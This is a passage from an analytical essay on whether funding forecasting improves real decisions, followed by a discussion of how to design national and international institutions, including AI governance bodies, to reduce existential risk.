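Some claims about the value of accuracy don't consider whether a better forecast would change a decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* quotes Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organisation RAND, who called the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan multi-trillion-dollar decisions. Matheny argued that forecasts one percentage point more accurate would be worth tens of billions of dollars. One per cent of several trillion is tens of billions, but a government that would go to war whether the forecast was 60% or 61% would save no money from the extra point.

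Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI forecasting, which closed in February 2026, asked for forecasts that were "action-guiding". It pointed out that most people could not act on the news that a candidate's chance of winning an election had risen from 45% to 60%. It described forecasts of a policy's effects, such as emissions under a particular carbon tax, as likely to be more useful. Usefulness also depends on the reader, since a campaign donor choosing between close races could act on the election forecast.

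### The 2026 dispute over funding

In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Marcus Abramovitch (2026) argues that donors have spent a great deal on forecasts that hardly anyone uses. He was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold for about a year, so he is hard to dismiss as someone who dislikes forecasting. He thinks donors started with a tool and then looked for problems it could solve. He can point to cage-free hens and lives saved by malaria nets, but not to a forecast that demonstrably improved a decision. If donors justify forecasting as hits-based giving, he argues, they should stop funding it when the hits don't come.

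He also notes that most of the money has gone to platforms and tools. If forecasts were valuable, he would expect donors to pay good forecasters to answer important questions. He suspects that forecasting keeps its funding because effective altruists enjoy it and it feels like useful work.

Abramovitch used Open Philanthropy's grant spreadsheets to estimate that effective altruist donors have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. His account contained at least one mistake. He wrote that the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, had received millions, but the centre replied that it had not and that most of its income came from clients. He accepted the correction. One commenter guessed that forecasting, even broadly defined, gets about $10 million a year of the money for AI and the long-term future. Another reported that Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund granted $15.9 million in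 2025.

These figures are compatible because they cover different periods and donors. Open Philanthropy has made forecasting grants since 2015, so $100 million would average about $9 million a year. The largest recipient may be the Forecasting Research Institute. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* records two grants to it in February 2025, worth $10.08 million over three years. Adding the earlier $6.3 million brings the institute's total to about $16.4 million.

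If each forecast is worth $100,000, as in the first example, $100 million of spending on forecasting would have to inform 1,000 decisions to break even. Far fewer would be enough if the decisions were larger. For example, Coefficient Giving expects to spend $1 billion or more on AI in 2026. Improving the results of that spending by 1.6% would be worth as much as the Forecasting Fund granted in 2025.

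Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, makes a similar argument in a comment on Abramovitch's post. Governments and donors are spending billions on AI policy, so it seems reasonable to spend a small fraction of that on finding out whose predictions to trust. Rosenberg says the institute has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models, advised senior US national security officials, and informed research at American and British agencies. Its work also appears in the International AI Safety Report and in major newspapers. Rosenberg concedes that the impact has been far from what he had hoped. *Announcing the Forecasting Research Institute*, published when the institute opened, said that forecasting had yet to fulfil its potential to inform decisions.

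Most of the details are confidential, so other donors can't check what the institute has shown its funders. An independent reviewer could sign a confidentiality agreement, ask the officials and companies what they did differently, and publish only the number of confirmed cases. Even a confirmed change might not be an improvement. One critic doubted that AI companies' policies were good, and suggested that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk could have made those policies worse. Rosenberg replied that the work had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists largely agree.

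Rosenberg also thinks malaria nets are the wrong comparison, and would rather compare the institute with research groups such as Our World in Data and the Centre for the Governance of AI. That is reasonable because these groups' effects are just as diffuse. But most of the institute's examples concern AI, and Rosenberg agreed with another critic that it should compete with other AI safety grants. Those grants are also a demanding comparison, although their results are often no easier to see.

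Part of the dispute is about what counts as forecasting. In the discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* on the website LessWrong, Abramovitch said he mainly meant tournaments and prediction markets, which produce a number. Eli Lifland broadly agreed with him about those, but was more enthusiastic about work like AI 2027, the scenario he co-wrote, because he saw its value as mostly in its reasoning. Defenders of forecasting often cite AI 2027 as a success, but Abramovitch expects its more aggressive predictions to fail and to make people in AI safety look foolish.

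### Talent and public debate

Some defenders say forecasting is worth funding even if nobody acts on the forecasts, because it reveals talented people. Several successful forecasters have gone on to prominent jobs in AI research and policy. Abramovitch asked whether forecasting had got them those jobs or whether able people tend to do well at both forecasting and such work. A lawyer answered that a high ranking on Metaculus had led to work with the research group Epoch AI. Abramovitch objected that this work was itself forecasting, although the lawyer said most of the resulting report was not.

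A funder can test the talent argument for forecasting the way it would judge a fellowship, by asking how many people forecasting added to the field. If a good fellowship adds one person per $250,000, $10 million a year of forecasting grants would have to add 40 people a year to match it on talent alone.

Others think forecasting has improved public debate. A commenter on LessWrong recalled that prominent news outlets gave Hillary Clinton about a 99% chance of winning the 2016 election, and credited prediction markets with the more sensible odds that outlets publish now. Markets may have helped, but election modelers also had good reason to learn from 2016. The commercial markets Kalshi and Polymarket have each raised billions of dollars, so election odds no longer depend on donors. These markets also do harm, since much of their business is sports betting.

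Some forecasting takes so little work that even a small benefit can justify it. The organiser of two annual surveys of AI forecasts wrote on LessWrong that the surveys are meant to show whether AI is progressing faster than people expected and who predicts it well, not to guide decisions directly. Setting up the 2026 survey took the organiser 18 hours and helpers perhaps another 20 to 60, and the organiser still found the decision to run it borderline.

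### Why organisations ignore forecasts

People who supply forecasts to organisations mostly blame failures on something other than inaccuracy. The founder of Cultivate Labs, which runs forecasting platforms, has worked with more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks since 2006. The founder says clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers didn't use the results, and never because the forecasts weren't accurate enough. Managers ignored accurate forecasts of late product launches and overspent budgets because acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control.

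A vendor has an obvious reason to blame its customers, but independent research reaches a similar conclusion. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed national security professionals about why US intelligence agencies had not systematically used prediction markets or polls, which are often more accurate than traditional analysis. Better accuracy would not remove any of the three main barriers they identified: bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of the platforms.

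Forecasters also tend to answer questions that nobody in government has asked. The Swift Centre's director, a former British Treasury official, complains that forecasters spend weeks perfecting the wording of a question, while senior officials often don't know which risks to look at. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute said at a conference in June that researchers should start with questions that policymakers care about, not with the academic literature.

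A forecast has to arrive before the decision it is meant to inform, so a four-month tournament can't help with a budget due in six weeks. *Forecasting in the Czech public administration*, which describes a project that the organisation Czech Priorities ran with Metaculus, suggests using tournaments to find good forecasters and a standing group of the best ones to advise officials. The tournaments would ask short-term, attractive questions, and the group would quickly answer the officials' harder ones.

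Policymakers also need the reasons behind the numbers. The Swift Centre's director has worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly, and expects a minister's staff to send back a briefing that contains a raw percentage. Czech officials were very positive about forecasters' written reasons. *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)*, a later account of the same project, recommends writing three to ten pages for a handful of questions. It also advises forecasters to pick issues that will get a document of their own, because officials don't want a long report in which only one chapter has probabilities.

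Many forecasts are written for no particular reader. When the Swift Centre's director asked dozens of officials about the large reports that donors had funded, most laughed and said they had no time for them. He would rather see donors pay for work inside institutions. The Bank of England and a training team that covers 50,000 British officials were once interested in workshops, but he couldn't find funding for them. He sells such workshops, so he has a financial interest in donors funding them. But getting forecasts used in government is expensive. The founder of Cultivate Labs says that reaching the people with budgets requires introductions from former senior officials, and that contracts then take months.

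A disagreement between forecasters can be more useful to an organisation than their average. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, which announces the winners of a 2026 essay prize, quotes the Swift Centre's director as saying that the benefit comes when two people in a room discover that their forecasts are 40 points apart and have to explain themselves. A Founders Pledge employee, commenting on Abramovitch's post in a personal capacity, reports that most people interviewed during a grant investigation for a security think tank's forecasting team held a similar view. They saw good forecasts almost as a side effect of asking better questions and bringing disagreements into the open. The employee also doubts that further gains in precision are worthwhile, arguing that no important institution would respond differently to 63% and 65%.

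### Forecasts that changed something

Public examples of forecasts changing decisions are scarce, and most come from people who supplied the forecasts. Rosenberg's best example is a set of grants for AI benchmarks. Participants in the 2022 existential risk tournament predicted that AI systems would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, and that this would do little to settle their disagreements about AI's impact. According to Rosenberg, Coefficient Giving told the institute that these predictions played a role in its decision to invite proposals for better benchmarks, and the public call cites the tournament. It is still unclear whether the funder would have invited the proposals without the forecasts.

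The Czech project produced 16 reports for participating institutions, and *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)* says "a handful" of these institutions had already acted on the information. They had all agreed to cooperate, so officials who never asked for forecasts would probably use them less often.

A forecast can also change a decision for the worse. One commenter on Abramovitch's post thinks that forecasts about the difficulty of producing cheap cultured meat plausibly redirected millions of dollars to better uses, such as campaigns against cages for hens. Another, who works on an evaluation of those forecasts, doubts that they moved donors in the right direction. If cheap cultured meat turns out to be easier to produce than forecast, the money may have left the better option.

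A researcher involved with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects predictions of study results, now uses those predictions to decide how many participants an experiment needs. This use is modest, but the decision is clear and the researcher can check the forecast within months.

Foundations use forecasts mostly to check their own judgement. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers often predict the outcomes of their grants and later compare the predictions with the results. GiveWell invited Metaculus users to forecast and comment on questions related to its funding. *Winners of the Forecast With GiveWell series* says this helps GiveWell test the reasons behind its grants, but doesn't name any grant that changed as a result. The prize pool was only $3,500, so one small improvement to a large grant could have justified the cost.

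*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, an August 2026 post by an employee of FutureSearch, ties forecasts to grants more directly. FutureSearch sells the AI forecaster used in the post. The forecaster estimated the chance that each of 18 AI safety proposals would achieve a chosen outcome by the end of 2028 if the donor gave nothing, part of the request or all of it. Each outcome required an outside person or organisation to act on the work, for example by adopting a method. The table shows four of the proposals and the cost of each extra percentage point of probability, calculated from the forecasts.

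| Proposal | Full request | Chance with no donation | Chance if fully funded | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | $1,000,000 | 39% | 70% | $32,000 |
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | $5,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | $57,000 |
| Forethought | $2,900,000 | 12% | 21% | $322,000 |

The Tarbell Center has the best chance of success, but it would probably succeed without this donor. The donation raises AI Safety Camp's chance by only ten percentage points, but at a low cost per point. The last column can't be used to rank the proposals because their outcomes differ too much in importance. For instance, ControlAI succeeds if 250 parliamentarians support its campaign, while the camp succeeds if outside groups adopt two of its projects. Nobody can fully check the forecasts, because each donor will give only one amount and nobody will see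 what a different amount would have done. The forecasts can still prompt a donor who has been asking whether a project will succeed to ask what the donation would change.

### Starting with the decision

An organisation can avoid many of these failures by describing the decision before it commissions the forecast. The ministry considering protective equipment might write this record:

| Item | Entry |
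|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to spend $10 million on protective equipment |
| Owner | The director of emergency planning |
| Date of decision | 1 March |
| Intended choice without the forecast | Don't buy |
| Question | Will a severe outbreak, as defined in the national plan, occur within five years? |
| Forecast that would change the choice | Above 2% |
| Forecast due | 1 February, with written reasons |
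| Check | On 1 April, compare the actual choice with the intended one |

The owner should be a person even if an AI system makes the forecast. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, wants predictive tools to inform decisions but a human to remain responsible for them.

The owner should record the intended choice before seeing the forecast. Otherwise, a forecast that agrees with the existing plan can easily get credit for it. A forecast that confirms the plan may still save time, for example by ending a costly investigation early, but the ministry should count that saving separately.

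Agreeing on the threshold in advance makes it harder for officials to decide later that 4% isn't high enough. It also shows whether the forecast is worth commissioning. If the owner can't name any probability that would change the choice, the ministry should spend the money on something else. The ministry should also agree in advance whose forecast will count. Otherwise, if superforecasters say 1% and specialists say 3%, officials can pick whichever number suits their plan. The founder of Cultivate Labs wants donors to fund research on such commitments, because without them leaders have good reason to ignore an awkward forecast.

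On 1 April, an evaluator can ask the decision's owner what changed and why. A new choice doesn't prove that the forecast caused it, since news or a budget cut might also have changed the owner's mind. A grantmaker with many similar decisions could provide forecasts for a random half of them and compare how often the choice changes in each half. The researcher from the Social Science Prediction Platform is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions.

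It is harder to tell whether the new choice was better. If the risk really is 4%, there will be no outbreak in 24 cases out of 25, and the equipment will look like a waste of money even though buying it was right. An evaluator therefore has to pool results from many decisions rather than judge the forecast by one case.

A small sample of decisions can also mislead a funder about how useful forecasts are. If forecasts change 5% of decisions, there is a 36% chance that they change none of the first 20. After 60 decisions that chance is below 5%, so a funder that has seen no changes by then has good reason to think the rate is lower than 5%. Setting such a limit on the number of decisions before the first grant would meet Abramovitch's demand that donors stop funding projects that don't work.

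This procedure suits a forecast with one main reader better than a published forecast with thousands. Suppose 1,000 readers each control $100,000, and a forecast has a 1% chance of changing how each reader spends that budget, with an average improvement of 20% when it does. The forecast would be worth $200,000, although only about ten readers would change anything. The publisher could look for these readers by asking a random sample to record a specific decision before the forecast comes out, then following up afterwards.

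## Designing institutions to govern existential risk

An accurate forecast changes little if no official has the duty or the power to act on it. An institution can give officials both, but its designers first need to know why governments neglect existential risk. An institution that addresses the wrong cause will cost money without reducing that neglect.

### Why governments neglect these risks

Safety from extinction is a global public good, so everyone benefits from it, including people who paid nothing. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world. A country with 4% of the world's people gets only about $4 billion of the benefit, so it won't pay for the safeguard alone, and it can hope that another country will. A large country may still find some measures worth buying for itself, as Shulman and Thornley argue for the United States, but it will buy less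 safety than the world needs.

Markets don't provide enough incentive to reduce extinction risks. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, quote Jason Matheny's remark that these risks are market failures, because someone who invests in reducing them gets no perceptible benefit. Insurance makes companies pay for many smaller dangers, but it can't do the same for extinction. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, points out that no insurer could pay out after humanity had gone extinct.

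Most of the people who would benefit from preventing an existential catastrophe are not yet born and can't vote. Officials also gain little from preventing a disaster, because voters see what the preparations cost but not the disaster they prevented. If a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 has a 1% chance of starting in any year, a government that cuts its preparations still has a 96% chance of finishing a four-year term without one starting.

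*Longtermist institutional reform* (John and MacAskill, 2020) divides the causes of political short-termism into poor knowledge, weak motivation and bad institutions. Politicians know more about the recent past than about the future, so they tend to repeat what worked last time. In early 2020, for example, some may have assumed that the new coronavirus would behave like SARS. Politicians also care more about people they know, and work with budgets that cover only a few years. Even politicians who want to plan further ahead struggle to win support, since voters suspect that the next government will break their promises. Founders Pledge is unsure how much each of these causes matters, so a designer can't tell in advance which one to correct first.

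Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes cooperation harder still. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes experiments in which players contribute money to avert a shared climate disaster. When they don't know how much is needed, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate.

### What an institution would have to do

Each failure calls for a different function, and each function needs its own powers.

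| Failure | Function | What the body needs |
|---|---|---|
| Officials notice a danger only after it has done harm | Scanning for hazards | Freedom to choose its own subjects |
| Nobody knows how likely or how bad the danger is | Assessing risk | Data from ministries and companies |
| Companies and countries gain by cutting corners | Setting standards | Authority to make rules, or members willing to adopt them |
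| Nobody trusts the others to keep the rules | Verifying compliance | Inspections, and a penalty for failing them |
| Agencies first discuss a crisis when it has already begun | Responding to emergencies | Agreed plans, reserves and a clear chain of command |
| People not yet born have no vote | Representing future people | A step in lawmaking that politicians can't skip |

Some of these functions conflict. A laboratory has good reason to report an accident to researchers who want to learn from it, but not if those researchers can also fine it. A designer may therefore want separate bodies for assessment and inspection.

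Mengesha finds useful models for emergencies outside AI. The International Health Regulations require countries to report signs of an outbreak within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, which helps avoid arguments about definitions during a crisis. Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans in advance for a set of scenarios. Each plan would name the event that triggers it, the action to take and the resources set aside. Companies could post a bond that they would lose if the event occurred and they did nothing.

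### The main design choices

A body that covers every hazard can notice a danger that no ministry is responsible for, and it doesn't need a new law each time a new technology appears. But someone who can inspect a reactor can't necessarily inspect a DNA supplier. A broad body is suited to scanning for new dangers, planning for emergencies and representing future people, while setting standards and carrying out inspections usually require specialists in one hazard.

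Politicians find an advisory body easier to accept than one with binding powers, and they have less reason to abolish it. Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary had one from 2008 to 2012. John and MacAskill conclude from these cases that bodies with a veto or similar powers are still too partisan to survive a change of government. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they are a reason for caution. However, ministers can ignore an advisory body without consequence. Requiring them to reply in public is a compromise, since they can still reject the advice but must give reasons that others can challenge.

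**Expert or political members.** Experts understand the hazard better than politicians do, but may leave out questions that don't interest them or that threaten their work. Molecular biologists voluntarily postponed some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on safety guidelines, which became the basis for much of the later regulation. But according to Sundaram, the meeting had about 150 molecular biologists and only one bioethicist, and it left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda. Political members can raise such questions and commit their governments, but they may also bargain over the scientific conclusions.

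A national body can demand records, impose fines and spend public money, but it can't stop a danger that begins abroad. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, argue that national rules on AI may fail to protect even the country that adopts them, because AI products and accidents can cross borders. An international body covers more of the danger but has to persuade governments to join. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, writes that a coordinating body with more members may take longer to reach a common understanding, and that the members with the most resources may dominate it.

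**New or existing bodies.** Stix thinks building a specialised body may be quicker and cheaper than changing an existing one. But a new body is hard to change once it exists, so a mistake in its original mandate may last. An existing body already has staff and legal powers, and a legislature can add to its duties, as the US Congress did with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The body then has to divide its attention between the new duty and its old ones.

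A fixed rule is simple, but in a fast-moving field it may soon be too strict or too lax. A rule can instead tighten when a specified event occurs. AI companies' safety policies already work this way, requiring stronger safeguards once a model shows a dangerous capability in testing. Mengesha warns that false alarms weaken support for such rules and that missed dangers let harm build up.

False alarms can be a serious problem. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 1,000 AI models are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. It will flag 16 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, so three in four alarms are false. If the regulator runs a second, independent test with the same error rates on the flagged models, about 13 dangerous models and 2 safe ones will fail both. Most of the remaining alarms are then correct, but the two tests together miss 7 of the 20 dangerous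 models. The regulator could therefore impose a short, reversible restriction after one failed test and a lasting one only after two.

### Reforms to national government

John and MacAskill propose four reforms, three of which they think governments could adopt now. One is to create research institutions inside government that report on long-term trends, the likely effects of policies and important matters neglected because of the electoral cycle. Each would choose its own subjects, and professional associations rather than politicians could select its researchers. The legislature might also have to read its reports and respond.

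The US Congress had a body somewhat like this from 1972 to 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff found its reports useful or very useful, and according to one analysis, its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. Congress still abolished it, so being useful to staff evidently doesn't guarantee support from the legislators who vote on an office's budget.

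The second proposal is a futures assembly, a permanent body of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens who advise the government on behalf of future generations. They would serve for about two years and earn roughly what legislators earn. No government had tried this when John and MacAskill wrote, so their evidence comes from ordinary citizens' assemblies, such as the Irish one that led to the referendum removing the country's constitutional ban on abortion. But a government would face much less anger for ignoring advice about people in the year 2200 than for ignoring advice about abortion, which many living Irish people cared intensely about and could campaign on.

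The third is a posterity impact statement, which lawmakers would have to publish for any bill with significant effects beyond the next two to four years. A bill in Britain's House of Lords would have required public bodies to assess how their proposals affect people at least 25 years ahead, or explain why they didn't need to. The penalty for a harmful bill could be embarrassment, or an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. Opponents could use the statements to delay bills, as they have often used environmental assessments to delay building projects, and claims about the distant future are even harder to settle. Having an independent research institution write the statements would reduce this problem, though opponents could still demand more statements.

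John and MacAskill suggest an upper house of parliament devoted to future generations, though they call the idea speculative. Its members would be citizens chosen by lot, some from among experts, and no bill could become law without its consent. Members' pensions would depend on how well their decisions turned out decades later. This is a weak incentive to prevent rare catastrophes, because a catastrophe would very probably not occur even if members were careless. Basing pensions on whether safeguards were completed and tested would reward careful members more reliably.

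### Ord's institution for lasting safety

In *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?*, Toby Ord (2022) asks what would keep existential risk permanently low, a condition he calls existential security. Reducing present dangers is not enough, because even a small risk accumulates over time. Founders Pledge calculates that with a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, humanity has less than a 37% chance of surviving for 1,000 years.

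Ord thinks much of the answer has to come from international institutions, and lists what one would need. It should be among the best at forecasting, so that it can spot risks early. The public and elites in many countries would have to trust it, and Ord suggests learning from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports the state of the science openly and with input from all nations. It would also have to get countries to accept burdens that fall unevenly. It would need strong and lasting support, because countries would have to give up some sovereignty. Ord compares the task to writing a constitution, which binds later generations but gives them a way to change it.

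Ord accepts that this support doesn't exist yet, and thinks it may come after a new crisis, as the United Nations came after the Second World War. That is plausible, but relying on it is risky because, as Ord stresses, there is no second chance after an existential catastrophe. Mengesha argues that countries have to build the ability to coordinate on AI governance before the kind of event that usually prompts them to do so. Designers can at least write the proposals now, so that governments have something sensible to adopt if a smaller disaster makes them willing.

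### Four international models for AI

Ho and colleagues group the international work that AI might require into four possible institutions, and say that existing bodies could fill some of these roles.

| Model | What it would do | A precedent | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish a scientific position on AI's opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Limited research to draw on; political pressure |
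| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | International Atomic Energy Agency | Keeping up with AI; getting countries to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give underserved countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance | The same systems can be dangerous; users may lack infrastructure |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading safety researchers computing power and access to models | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to models; taking researchers away from AI companies |

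Only the governance organization directly addresses each country's incentive to cut corners, because only it might check whether other countries comply. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, but note that rival powers may share an interest in safe AI. They also suggest, more speculatively, that access to advanced AI could be a reward for joining. The collaborative would then help with safety as well as development, but it would also spread the technology that the governance organization is trying to control.

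### The UN's panel, its dialogue and the call for a framework

The UN has put AI experts and political representatives in separate bodies. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which resembles Ho and colleagues' commission. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. The panel has 40 members, who serve until February 2029 and publish an assessment every year, as Minkara explains for the UN's information centre in Washington. Neither body makes rules or inspects anyone. A draft of the founding resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), excluded military AI from their work.

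The dialogue has broadened participation. According to allAfrica (2026), 111 of the countries at its first meeting, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. At the meeting, the panel warned in a preliminary report that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026).

The United States objects to the panel. The Inquirer reported that a US representative said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments may influence, and complained that the selection of members was not transparent. The complaint about authority is weak, since the panel has no authority over any country. The complaint about transparency is stronger. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has said that the 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by three UN bodies,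 but the number of candidates doesn't show why the UN chose these 40.

On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged governments to develop it within a year and back it with credible, independent oversight. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. In September, Guterres had argued that voluntary pauses in AI development would not work if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

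The framework would add standards and verification, which the panel and the dialogue lack. It is unlikely to succeed without the largest powers. The summit called on governments only to "begin discussions", and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press them to meet the deadline. Guterres also concedes that the UN is not adequately equipped to deal with power that is moving from states to companies. CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) adds that major powers increasingly bypass the UN.

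### The Paris Call

A smaller group can move faster. On 9 November 2026, six governments and ten AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). By the Barbados summit, French President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories.

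The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) contains some real commitments. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Both agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. An outsider could check in a year whether the repository exists.

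Other parts are much looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the declaration doesn't specify who decides when that is. The signatories see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help with serious incidents. The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk beyond which a company must stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks effective enforcement, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

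The Paris Call covers standards and information sharing, but no one verifies compliance. Macron has suggested requiring companies to agree to its principles in order to access markets. That would give companies a reason to sign, but not a reason to comply unless governments also agreed on a test that a company could fail.

### Objections

Capture is a danger because AI companies and laboratories employ many of the people who understand the hazards. An institution that relies on these employers for staff and data may come to see risk as they do. Ho's team included several people who worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which a governance organization would have to oversee. Mengesha proposes that an independent panel with rotating members choose the scenarios for the registry. Rotation makes it harder for a company to win over the panel permanently, but members with short terms may already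 be looking for their next job in the industry. Banning them from such jobs for a year or two after they leave the panel would help, but it would put off some good candidates.

An institution can also create false confidence. Before COVID-19, experts ranked the United Kingdom among the best-prepared countries, but Founders Pledge notes that it performed less well than hoped. A minister who has a written plan may feel that the problem has gone away. The best remedy is to test plans with unannounced exercises and publish the failures where that is safe.

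The most serious objection to ambitious proposals is that they would concentrate power. Bertrand Russell wanted a world government with a monopoly of military force. In 2019 Nick Bostrom considered how to protect a world in which some future invention would, by default, destroy the civilisation that made it. According to Sundaram, Bostrom saw much stronger surveillance and global governance as one of the few workable answers, though he conceded that it might not be desirable overall. A body powerful enough to stop any dangerous technology could also be powerful enough to prevent its own removal. Some writers count a permanent worldwide dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, so such a body might itself cause one.

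Designers can divide powers between several bodies and make emergency powers expire, although this slows the response to a real emergency. Sundaram also argues that governance need not come only from the top. Scientists' training, professional standards and shared norms affect what they do in the laboratory. Norms can prevent many mistakes by well-meaning researchers, and the pause before Asilomar seems to have held without any law. But norms do little against someone who wants to cause harm, so they can't replace inspections altogether.

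These institutions' right to decide is also open to question. *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, a post that reprints Ord's essay, objects that political elites can't generate trust, which has to grow from communities upwards. Futures assemblies partly answer this objection, because anyone might be chosen for one. But no assembly can include or consult future people, so anyone who claims to speak for them can present personal opinions as theirs. This is a good argument against giving their representative a veto, but a much weaker one against an office that only publishes evidence and asks ministers to respond to it.

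### A national office for catastrophic risk

This example uses a hypothetical parliamentary democracy of 50 million people that wants such an office. The office would scan for hazards, assess them and require ministers to respond. It wouldn't make rules, inspect companies or run emergency services, so companies would have less reason to hide information from it and politicians less reason to fear it. The figures below are judgement calls.

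**Mandate.** The law requires the office to report on any event that could kill at least 500,000 residents, or 1% of the population, whatever the cause, including technologies that nobody has invented yet. The high threshold keeps floods and ordinary winter flu from taking up most of the office's time. The office chooses its own subjects, though parliament can request up to a quarter of its work. Every two years it publishes a range of probabilities for each hazard and lists nearer-term events that would change those probabilities.

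**Leadership.** The director serves a single seven-year term, which is longer than a parliamentary term and means the director never has to seek reappointment. Scientific and professional associations draw up a shortlist, and a committee with equal numbers of government and opposition members chooses from it. Outside reviewers serve three-year terms and check each major report. The director and reviewers may not work for any company the office has assessed until two years after they leave.

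**Access to information.** Ministries must give the office documents within 30 days. Only the minister can refuse, in writing, and a parliamentary committee with security clearance can overrule the refusal. The office can also require companies and laboratories to supply accident records and safety tests, and a court can fine those that don't. The office may not pass this material to regulators unless it finds an immediate danger to life. Before the office publishes, a specialist removes anything that would help someone cause a catastrophe, and the committee receives the full version.

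**Budget.** The office receives $20 million a year, adjusted for inflation and fixed for seven years at a time. Cutting the budget sooner requires a separate recorded vote, so a government can't hide the cut in a larger bill. This won't stop a determined majority, like the one in Congress that defunded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, but it makes abolition more conspicuous. The office should also answer short questions from members of every party, because an office that only one party values will probably not survive that party's loss of power.

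**Duty to respond.** The office can issue up to ten formal notices a year, each addressed to a named minister. The limit forces the office to choose, and makes it harder for ministers to complain that they had no time to read the notices. The minister has 60 days to accept or reject each recommendation. A minister who accepts one must name a responsible official, a budget and a date, and a minister who rejects one must address the office's evidence. A minister who misses the deadline must explain why to parliament within two weeks. For urgent dangers, the office can shorten the deadline to three days.

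Every two years, before the office's report, 100 randomly chosen citizens consider how much the country should pay now to protect later generations. The office publishes their advice beside its own, so readers can see where the experts and the citizens disagree.

Suppose the office asks the country's 12 suppliers of synthetic DNA for their records and finds that four don't screen orders for dangerous sequences. On 1 March it sends the health minister a notice recommending compulsory screening and surprise test orders. It leaves the four names out of the public version so that nobody can use it to find a supplier that doesn't screen. In a reply on 20 April, the minister accepts compulsory screening, with a December deadline, but rejects the test orders because they would cost $2 million a year.

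The office publishes the reply, and the parliamentary committee asks the minister how anyone will know whether suppliers obey the rule. The law does not compel the minister to give in. A year after the notice, the office reports whether the rule is in force and whether the responsible official spent the money. Even if all 12 suppliers comply, a customer they refuse can still order from abroad, so the notice should also include a question to the minister about which other governments the country will approach for a common rule.

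## Assessing whether an institution lowers risk

An office like that could issue all ten notices every year, get a reply to each and still leave the country as exposed as before. Parliament might also have created the office without the group that campaigned for it. An evaluator therefore must check three separate claims: that a particular group caused the institution to exist, that the institution changed what governments or companies do, and that those changes lowered risk.

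Suppose a group says its campaign made people safer by getting a law passed. A funder is 50% sure that the campaign was decisive, 80% sure that the law changed companies' conduct, and 30% sure that the new conduct, if it happened, lowered risk. The group's claim requires all three, so it has a 12% chance of being true. Each step needs its own evidence. A legislator's files, for example, can show who wrote a clause but not how accident rates changed.

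### Who caused the institution to exist

To judge whether a lobby group influenced a law, evaluators look closely at how the law came about, because nobody can rerun the legislative session without the lobby group and there is no comparison group for a single law.

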